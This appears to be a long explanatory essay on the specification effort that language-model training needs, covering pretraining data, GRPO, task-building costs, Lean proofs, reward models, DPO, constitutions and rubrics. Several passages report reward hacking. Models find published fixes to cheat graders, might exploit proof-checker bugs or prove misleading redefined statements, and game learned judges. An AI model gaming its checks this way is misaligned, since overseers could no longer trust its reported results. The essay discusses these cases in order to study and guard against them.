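Language models acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict part of the input from the rest, an objective like the one Marblestone suspects the cortex uses. The objective and the core of the learning algorithm are both very short, so the task knowledge has to be in the data. When developers then train a model to solve problems, they put much of their effort into building tasks and writing programs that grade the answers. Formal mathematics is the most favourable case, where two correct lines of code can be enough to specify a proof of 17 million lines.

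### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})}$$

where *x_t* is the token that actually comes next. If the model gave that token a probability of 1/8, the token adds 3 bits to the sum, and if it gave it 1/2, only 1 bit. The optimizer adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, then does the same with more text.

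Nothing in this procedure is specific to French, chemistry or chess. If developers cut recordings of birdsong into tokens and ran the same code on them, the network would learn about birdsong. People put a lot of work into the text from which a model learns chemistry, but they wrote it for other readers, so developers get this knowledge without having to specify it, though they still have to choose the text.

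Finzi and colleagues argue that a modern system's success often depends less on its architecture than on its training data, and that existing theory gives little guidance on choosing that data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives evidence for the first point. It reports that among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the differences between architectures can nearly disappear once researchers have tuned each model carefully. Stronger data lets a model learn more skills from the same training budget.

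### The same recipe with different text

*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained small language models, with 58 million parameters, and changed only the training text, keeping the architecture, training recipe and tests the same. Some tests were about acceptability (whether a sentence is well formed), and others were about state tracking (following how a situation changes). The text that produced the better model on one kind of test produced the worse model on the other, and this reversal appeared again when the researchers repeated the comparison.

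So there may be no best text until someone decides which skill matters more. Whoever decides this is using the data, instead of a reward, to specify what the model should do.

*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) gives an example of such choices. In every run, 70% of the tokens came from the same collection of Python code. The researchers varied only how they divided the other 30% among three sources, one of which was a set of tasks that a language model wrote from the text of research papers. If each source's share of that 30% changes in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 66 possible mixtures, and specifying one takes about six bits. With ten sources there would be 92,378 mixtures, and specifying one would take about 16.5 bits. That is still very short, but testing each mixture takes a complete training run. The weights in the walking robot's reward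 were also slow to find, even though they were short to write.

Results like these also depend on the recipe that researchers hold fixed. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of reference models for comparing datasets, used settings that its developers chose in trials on two of the datasets. They warn that the settings may suit those two better than the rest. A new algorithm can therefore require new work on the data, just as it can require new work on the rewards that Booth and colleagues studied.

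Pretraining fits the relocation claim well, but the knowledge went into the data rather than the objective, which stayed the same as models learned to do more. Pretraining fits strict conservation poorly, because one choice of text serves every task people later give the model.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Predicting text teaches a model to continue it plausibly, but a plausible answer can be wrong. For problems with checkable answers, developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples several answers to each question, and a verifier checks each one, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on a program. The optimizer then makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. AlphaEvolve's evaluators also score a model's output, but AlphaEvolve uses the scores to choose which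 programs to revise, whereas reinforcement learning uses them to change the model itself.

A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples a group of *G* answers to the same question and gives answer *i*, with reward *r_i*, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

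where std is the standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly the optimizer pushes an answer's probability up or down. Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\left(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2\right)} \approx 0.433$$

The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

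| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

GRPO is a simplified version of proximal policy optimization, or PPO. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the model, to predict the eventual reward from each point in an answer. It then gives each token an advantage, which measures how much better things went than this network predicted. GRPO drops the second network. It uses the group's average reward as the prediction and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It keeps PPO's limit on how far a single update can move the model.

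This is about as clean a test of the hypothesis as practice offers, because the simpler algorithm has one fewer network while the verifier could stay the same. Extra computation replaced the network, since the model has to answer each question several times.

The table also shows that GRPO teaches the model nothing when all the answers in a group get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. People therefore have to supply questions that the model gets right only some of the time. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people from AI laboratories and from start-ups that build training tasks for them, report that several wanted the model to succeed on at least 2 to 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. At a success rate of 2%, a group of four answers contains a correct one only 8% of the time, but a group of 64 does so 73% of the time. This is the bootstrap problem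 from evolutionary robotics, and again either better-chosen tasks or more computing can solve it. PPO would have the same problem, because its second network would soon learn to predict failure on a question the model always gets wrong, and further failures would then teach the model nothing.

### What DeepSeek's verifier left out

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made this method famous. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. During training, its success rate on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it expected R1-Zero to find ways to exploit them.

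But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages. Its short reward was enough for getting answers right but didn't discourage either problem. To produce R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of readable examples for the model to imitate first, added a reward for staying in one language, and used learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness. DeepSeek therefore had to use data or other parts of the objective to specify what the verifier didn't cover.

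### The price of a task

AI labs have since extended this kind of training from mathematics and programming to office work and other computer use. Each task needs a prompt and a grader, and most also need an environment for the model to act in. Barber and Denain's examples include a copy of Airbnb, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel, where it must build a table that matches a reference solution.

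Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to a seller whose figures a researcher at an AI laboratory confirmed. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 2 to 20 hours of an expert's time. A few complex software tasks cost about $20,000. The environment costs extra. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. But many tasks can share one environment, so a $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each.

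Much of the effort goes into making graders that a model can't cheat. A model asked to fix a bug may find the fix in later versions of the project or search for a published solution. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for reward hacking, and interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. Even a grader without loopholes can miss part of what people want, because some programs that pass the same tests are better designed than others.

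Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed a budget of more than $1 billion for a year of such environments. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went on the environments themselves. The budget is still small next to the cost of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate about 40 times the environment budget.

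This is a lot of specification, but we can't conclude from the amount that it equals the effort that developers saved by using such generic algorithms.

PPO would need the same graded tasks as GRPO, so the simpler algorithm didn't cause the spending. The laboratories are also training models to do things no earlier program could do, so the set of tasks isn't fixed. And once a model has learned from a task, its users benefit without anyone writing a grader for their requests.

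### Two lines and 61 gigabytes

A proof assistant is software that checks mathematical proofs. In Lean, the one most popular among mathematicians, the theorem and its proof are written as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. This gives an AI system a nearly perfect verifier.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function *ζ* equals zero. Apart from the negative even numbers, all of them should have a real part of 1/2. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the formal statement, which is two lines long. In ordinary notation it reads

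$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}: \quad \zeta(s) = 0,\;\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\},\;\; s \neq 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The Lean version has fewer than 150 characters, while the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, over 400 million times as much.

The statement can be this short only because Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already defines the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes the project that added this definition, along with proofs of well-known facts about it, such as *ζ*(2) = π²/6. Those proofs also test the definition, because they would probably have failed if it were wrong. Sutherland also exported the statement of the hypothesis and four related statements with all the definitions they depend on, which came to 351 megabytes. By that measure, the proof is only about 175 times as long as the specification. But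 the contributors to Mathlib wrote those definitions for use throughout mathematics, so Alpöge didn't have to write them again.

In terms of description length, the proof adds almost nothing to the statement. A short program could try every string of symbols in order of length until the kernel accepted one as a proof of the hypothesis. Like the perfect chess program, it would take far too long to run. An AI system that finds a proof in a reasonable time saves computation without needing a longer statement.

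The savings in human work are just as striking. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI proofs tend to be long-winded. Pruning cut another project's work on sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Even so, saving all that labour did not require anyone to write a longer statement of Fermat's theorem.

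People contributed more than a formal statement to these results. According to Liu (2026), in *黎曼猜想证明获认证*, Alpöge first steered the search towards a suitable approach, and Claude moved far ahead of him near the end. OpenAI says its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, involved less of this guidance. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents found that solutions can "blow up". According to OpenAI, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours, and a model then took 17 more to formalize and verify the proof.

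### Who checks the checker?

The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines exactly matched that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

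The comparison tools address a kind of reward hacking. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that Lean's syntax is so flexible that someone can redefine the natural numbers, or basic operations on them, and then prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", which contain the theorem with a gap where the proof should be. People can then agree on the statement to be proved separately from the code an AI system writes to prove it.

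The kernel can contain mistakes too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that an AI system might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen any do so unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers and users responded by building more checkers, 36 of which are now included in a public comparison, and Breitner wrote one with a formal proof of its correctness. Stronger AI therefore did create new work on the verifier, but the same checkers work for every theorem, so the effort per proof falls as more proofs are written.

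### Proving something else

No checker can tell whether a formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false:

$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \geq 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so whoever writes the statement has to add that *a*, *b* and *c* are positive. A human reader would have assumed this, much as programmers assume that a sorted list keeps its original numbers.

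Some theorems also need far more than two lines to state, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the concepts involved.

| Theorem | Code needed to state it, beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of essential definitions |

An AI system proved the formal version of the classification, but the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded.

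The same post examines the Lean code that OpenAI published with 290 of its theorems in October 2026. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw that Lean had accepted it could easily assume it did.

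*Formal Conjectures* (2026) has the most detailed figures on how often people and machines get a statement wrong. It describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind. Contributors have corrected 291 that didn't match their source's intended meaning. At least 83% of these errors arose in translating sources that were accurate and explicit. The researchers also audited 100 statements from a fixed test set and found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Weaker statements are the most dangerous in training or research because a system can prove one and appear to have solved the real problem, while an impossible statement mostly wastes computing time.

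Careful formal statements can be useful later. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the collection already contained a formal version of the problem, which OpenAI used with only minor technical changes. By contrast, in a January 2026 discussion on a forum for Lean users, Skrivan looked up the formal statement behind an earlier claimed proof about the same equations and concluded that the statement was probably wrong (Vergo and Skrivan, 2026).

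AI now drafts many of the formal statements. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test built from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, takes 50 of its 68 statements from the DeepMind collection. Software wrote the other 18, and a researcher on the project reviewed each one. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses statements that an AI agent wrote about sequences of whole numbers. These are fairly unlikely to contain errors because they involve only simple operations, not long chains of definitions.

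Automated provers also help find mistakes. DeepMind regularly runs one on the whole collection, and when it proves or disproves an open conjecture, a person usually finds that the conjecture had been misstated. A stronger optimizer can therefore reduce the hours people spend getting a specification right, contrary to the hypothesis.

Lean could confirm that the AI proofs of Erdős's problem 728 were valid, but mathematicians still had to judge which question Erdős had meant to ask. The problem was vague as stated on the website that collects his problems, and the first AI proof settled one reading of it, possibly not the one he had in mind. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a second proof, produced by an AI system called Aristotle on January 6, 2026, led people to regard the problem as fully solved.

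## How much must people specify to build a reward model?

Most requests to a language model have no verifier. No program can check whether a eulogy is moving or advice is tactful, so developers train a reward model to score answers in place of a human judge. The judgements it learns from contain little information, because the network already learned most of what it needs during pretraining. Deciding what counts as a good answer can still take a lot of work.

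### From two answers to a score

Developers first write guidelines on what makes an answer good. A language model then writes two answers to the same question, and a person or another language model picks the better one. Developers ask for a choice because people find it hard to give an answer an absolute score. After collecting thousands of choices, they fit a function *r* that gives every answer a score, using the formula

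$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If answer *a* scores one point more than answer *b*, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers *a*. If it scores three points more, the chance is 95%. The function *r* is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts *r* so that the formula gives the raters' choices a higher probability.

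Some sets of choices don't fit any scores. Suppose one rater ranks three answers *a*, *b*, *c*, a second ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three raters prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. The formula fits these choices best by giving all three answers the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

The guidelines are short, but a single line can greatly affect how a model is rated. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) told crowdworkers comparing two harmless answers to mark down evasive ones. One model became evasive after long training and was rated poorly for harmlessness based on the crowdworkers' choices. The same model ranked as the most harmless of three on an automatic harm score that didn't include this rule.

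### At most 12.5 kilobytes

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit. So 100,000 choices carry at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, about as much as 2,000 words of plain text. They carry even less if raters make mistakes. If a random quarter of the choices are wrong, each one carries at most

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 + \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{4}{3}\right) \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

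and all 100,000 together carry about 2.4 kilobytes.

The largest reward models that Kundu and colleagues trained had 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 2.8 trillion bits, 28 million times the 100,000 bits that 100,000 choices can supply. A network stores less information than its parameters could hold, but it couldn't learn English from 100,000 bits, let alone medicine or etiquette. Most of what it learns must come from pretraining.

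This count includes only the choices, and the questions can contain far more text. Crowdworkers wrote 179,840 requests for help for the same study, or about 9 megabytes of text if each was 50 characters long. The questions influence which kinds of behaviour the reward model learns to judge, but they don't indicate which answer is better.

### Removing the reward model

In the standard recipe, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model and then use an algorithm such as PPO to make the policy's answers score higher. They also penalise the policy for moving too far from the model it started as, *π*_ref. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the quantity to maximise is

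$$J = E[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from those of the starting model, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a much simpler method, known as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which begins with an exact formula for the policy that maximises *J*:

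$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z(x)* is a constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to *x* add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when we put this reward into the preference formula. That leaves

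$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\right)$$

which contains only the policy and the starting model. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the raters' choices. For example, suppose *β* is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of answer *a* and halved that of *b*. The difference in implied reward is 0.5 × log 4 ≈ 0.69, so the policy implies that a rater would prefer *a* two times out of three.

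DPO drops the separate reward model and the loop in which the policy keeps generating new answers to be scored, but it still uses preference data. It is a good test of the hypothesis because the algorithm became simpler while the task and the form of the specification stayed the same. If the work saved on the algorithm must be made up in specification, DPO should need more or better data to reach the same performance.

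### Did the data requirement grow?

DPO's inventors reported that it matched or beat existing methods with almost no tuning. Later comparisons were less favourable. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods using the same starting models and data, and PPO did better overall on every dataset. On average, PPO led by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness.

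*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, puts PPO's advantage over DPO at 2.5%, compared with a gain of 8% from better preference data. Developers who switch to DPO could therefore make up the loss by improving their data, as the hypothesis predicts. But the review also reports that SimPO, which is even simpler, consistently outperforms DPO. This is hard to explain if every simplification requires better data to maintain performance.

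Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that DPO sometimes needs more comparisons than a separate reward model. In their example, an answer consists of two tokens, and only *k* of the first token's *d* features affect its contribution to the reward. With *n* comparisons, the error of a separate reward model can shrink in proportion to *k* log *d* / *n*, but DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to *d* / *n*. If 50 out of 1,000 features matter, *k* log *d* is about 345, so DPO needs roughly three times as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. DPO needs more because a policy has to take into account what could follow the first token when choosing it. Its probabilities therefore have to include a value function as well as the reward, and the value function can depend on all the features.

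Shi and colleagues also tested this on a small language model with between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, and the separate reward model did better as the data became scarcer. However, DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model's layers, which left it too weak to represent the true reward. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) similarly proves that if no available reward model can express what people want, the standard recipe has an error that more data can't remove, while DPO keeps improving.

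More comparisons don't always help DPO either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO produced a policy with an average true reward of 1.17. With 50 comparisons of one pair and five of each of the others, twice as many overall, the average was only about 0.9, and DPO ranked the answers in the wrong order. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which kept DPO fixed and varied the data, a carefully selected mixture beat larger datasets. A simpler algorithm may therefore require more careful data selection, which the number of comparisons doesn't measure.

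### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why a separate reward model should help at all. It learns from the same choices as DPO, so it can't contain any information about people's preferences that those choices lack. They prove that, under ideal conditions, DPO and training with a reward model give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

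Their experiments on summarising text turned out differently. They updated the policy with DPO in both versions, so the optimizer couldn't explain any difference. In one version, the policy learned directly from the original preference data. In the other, they trained a reward model on the same data, had the policy write 25 summaries of each text, and used the summaries with the highest and lowest scores as a new pair. GPT-4o preferred summaries from the version with the reward model 10 to 12 percentage points more often. This lead stayed about the same as they increased the amount of preference data within the range they tested.

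Swamy and colleagues explain this by arguing that a reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it. In a maze, a learner can work out the reward from a few examples showing that it is best to reach the exit without crossing a wall. To learn the policy directly, it needs examples of the best direction in every cell. The robot's goal in the ten-cell building was also much shorter to specify than its policy. If networks learn simple functions from less data, they can learn the reward first, and reinforcement learning can then compute the policy from it.

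If this explanation is right, the lead should disappear when the reward is no simpler than the policy. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning, and the lead shrank to at most about one point. They also replaced the judgement of quality with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference summary. A reward model can predict this score perfectly only if it has learned the reference summaries, and a policy that had learned them could just copy them. The reward model gave no advantage in this test.

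These are good tests, but they all involved summaries. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They find that the reward implied by a policy depends more on superficial cues, such as particular words, than a separate reward model's scores do. They also present evidence against rival explanations.

Whichever explanation is right, removing the reward model often makes each comparison less useful. This is some of the best evidence that simplifying an algorithm can increase specification effort. It supports the idea that effort moves into the data more than the idea that total effort stays the same, because the increase depends on the task and the reward model, and sometimes there is none.

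### Nine principles instead of twenty

Developers can also replace most of the human choices with written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares the two answers using a list of principles called a constitution. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues used this method to test how detailed the principles have to be, but models have improved so much since then that the results are mainly of historical interest.

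They wanted a reward model that would give low scores to statements expressing five traits, such as a desire for power or self-preservation. For the specific constitution, they wrote four principles for each trait, 20 in all. For the general one, they wrote nine versions of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity. One is the question of which response is "less existentially risky for the human race". Together, the nine versions are about 1,000 characters long.

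When researchers used the same questions and answers with both constitutions, the general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits. The general principles worked worst for an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. This may be because this trait has little to do with the good of humanity.

Kundu and colleagues then applied the general principles to 97,706 questions, which a language model had written using 44 earlier questions as examples. The resulting reward model was better at recognising ordinary harmful answers than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. People supplied only a page or two of text, and the language model provided the rest of the specification from what it had learned in pretraining.

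Kundu and colleagues trained reward models of five sizes on the same data, and the general principles seemed to work only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters. Whether the same short specification was enough therefore depended on the size of the model, even though the learning algorithm was equally simple at every size.

The general principles weren't enough, either. A policy trained with them alone became less and less helpful. Adding 97,706 human choices about helpfulness fixed this, and the resulting policy was almost as harmless as one trained with principles aimed directly at harmful answers.

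Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that it is a "potentially huge problem" for the AI system to decide what "good for humanity" means. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the system may favour perspectives common in its training data, and that developers may find this hard to detect before people use it. A short constitution saves effort only if the model interprets it as its designers intended. The specific principles also gave finer control over particular harms, so the right amount of detail depends on how much control the designers want.

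### From 58 principles to 84 pages

AI companies still write specifications longer than one sentence. Anthropic's May 2023 constitution was a list of principles, and *C3AI* (2025) uses 58 principles from Anthropic. The company replaced the original constitution because Claude struggled to apply it to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The replacement is over 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*) and fills 84 pages (Sibarium, 2026, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*).

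OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describe recent revisions, which lengthened some parts and shortened others.

| Date | Document | Length or changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Anthropic's first constitution | A list of principles |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's new constitution | Over 35,000 tokens, 84 pages |
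| August 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec | Removed guidance for models that didn't reason before answering; added guidance on teenagers, false premises, and capabilities and limits |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec | Removed most detailed style guidance; added guidance on context, human oversight and human agency |

*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) is longer than the previous version partly because it explains the reasons behind the company's intentions, so the added length doesn't clearly support the hypothesis. A model that knows the reason for a rule may be able to handle cases the rule doesn't mention, so a longer explanation can replace many separate rules.

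OpenAI's changes show that better models can make specifications both shorter and longer. OpenAI could delete advice that newer models no longer need, but it had to add guidance on using memories and past conversations, which older models couldn't access. Some of the growth therefore comes from people giving the models more to do.

Length is a poor measure of effort for other reasons too. Assuming about four characters per token, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* takes up about 140 kilobytes, 11 times the most that 100,000 choices could take up. Yet a person could read it in about two hours, while making 100,000 choices at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. We don't know how long it took to write, but *Claude's Constitution* credits many people and several Claude models.

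Some text also adds length without specifying much. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One example of a hard trade-off could be more useful than ten easy ones, but would probably take longer to write because people at the company would have to agree on the answer.

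Shortening a specification can take more effort than keeping it as it is. *C3AI* compared how Anthropic's 58 principles applied to 300 conversations and used a statistical method to choose 15 for training.

Finally, describing a behaviour in writing isn't enough to make a model behave that way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Developers still have to turn the text into training data and rewards and check the results. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec.

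### A checklist for each question

General principles leave a lot to the judge's interpretation. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, often written for one particular question. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion *c_j* a weight *w_j*, so the reward can be a weighted average:

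$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Suppose someone asks what to do about chest pain. The rubric might give 5 points for advising them to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for using plain language. An answer that does everything except ask about symptoms gets 7 out of 10.

A verifier is the special case with one criterion. An optimizer such as GRPO can use a reward with one criterion or several without modification. The chest pain question needs a longer objective because a good answer has several parts, not because of the learning algorithm. This fits the claim that specification effort has no regular relation to the simplicity of the learning algorithm.

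Writing rubrics can take a lot of expert time. If an expert needs 15 minutes to write one for each question, 10,000 questions take 2,500 hours. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), researchers first used expert rubrics to evaluate models on complex work and have more recently used them in training, so some of this effort can serve both purposes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a system that extracts a rubric for each question from web pages. People had already written the knowledge in those pages for other readers, as they had with the text used for pretraining.

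Rubrics are also useful where a verifier exists. The survey describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even if the final answer is right. It also reports that combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone.

With a language model as the judge, people don't have to score every answer, but the objective is less exact. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a policy can't directly manipulate an exact checker. A learned judge has to interpret phrases like "plain language", and a policy trained against it for long enough may find answers that it wrongly scores highly.

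### When principles conflict

A longer specification has more parts that can conflict with each other. Doubling the number of principles from 58 to 116 raises the number of pairs from 1,653 to 6,670. Most pairs will never conflict, but nobody can check thousands of them for every situation in which they might.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) automated part of this work. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between two values, and collected responses from twelve leading models. They found contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and cases where the specification was too coarse to distinguish better responses from worse ones. The models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly.

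Disagreement between models is useful because a computer can measure it without being given the right answer. The computer can then send the few scenarios where the models disagree most to the people who write the specification, much as automated provers help mathematicians find misstated conjectures.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) observes that when principles conflict, raters and training algorithms have a lot of discretion in ranking answers. If the document doesn't resolve the conflict, the specification depends partly on individual raters' choices, and developers may not notice until two models trained on the same document behave differently. Software can find scenarios that expose these conflicts, but people still have to decide which value should take priority.

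## Does a stronger optimizer need a more exact reward?

A stronger optimizer often needs a more exact reward, because it is better at finding behaviour that the reward scores too highly. Some of the newest language models are exceptions, and exploit flawed tests less often than older ones.

This claim is separate from conservation because an algorithm can become stronger without becoming simpler or more complicated, as when the simulated bird planned more moves ahead.

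### Where the true score peaks

Testing how far a reward model can be trusted requires knowing how good the answers really are, and asking people to judge every answer is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by treating the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score. Researchers still use this design, although the models in the paper are long out of date.

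They compared two optimizers. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and a program picks the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. With both optimizers, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, a measure of how far optimization has moved the answers. The gold scores fitted these curves:

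$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

*α* sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and *β* sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. Both constants depend on the proxy and the optimizer.

Suppose *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1 for best-of-*n* sampling. The true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10. We can work out how many answers *n* this takes, because the KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

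| Answers per question | Distance *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

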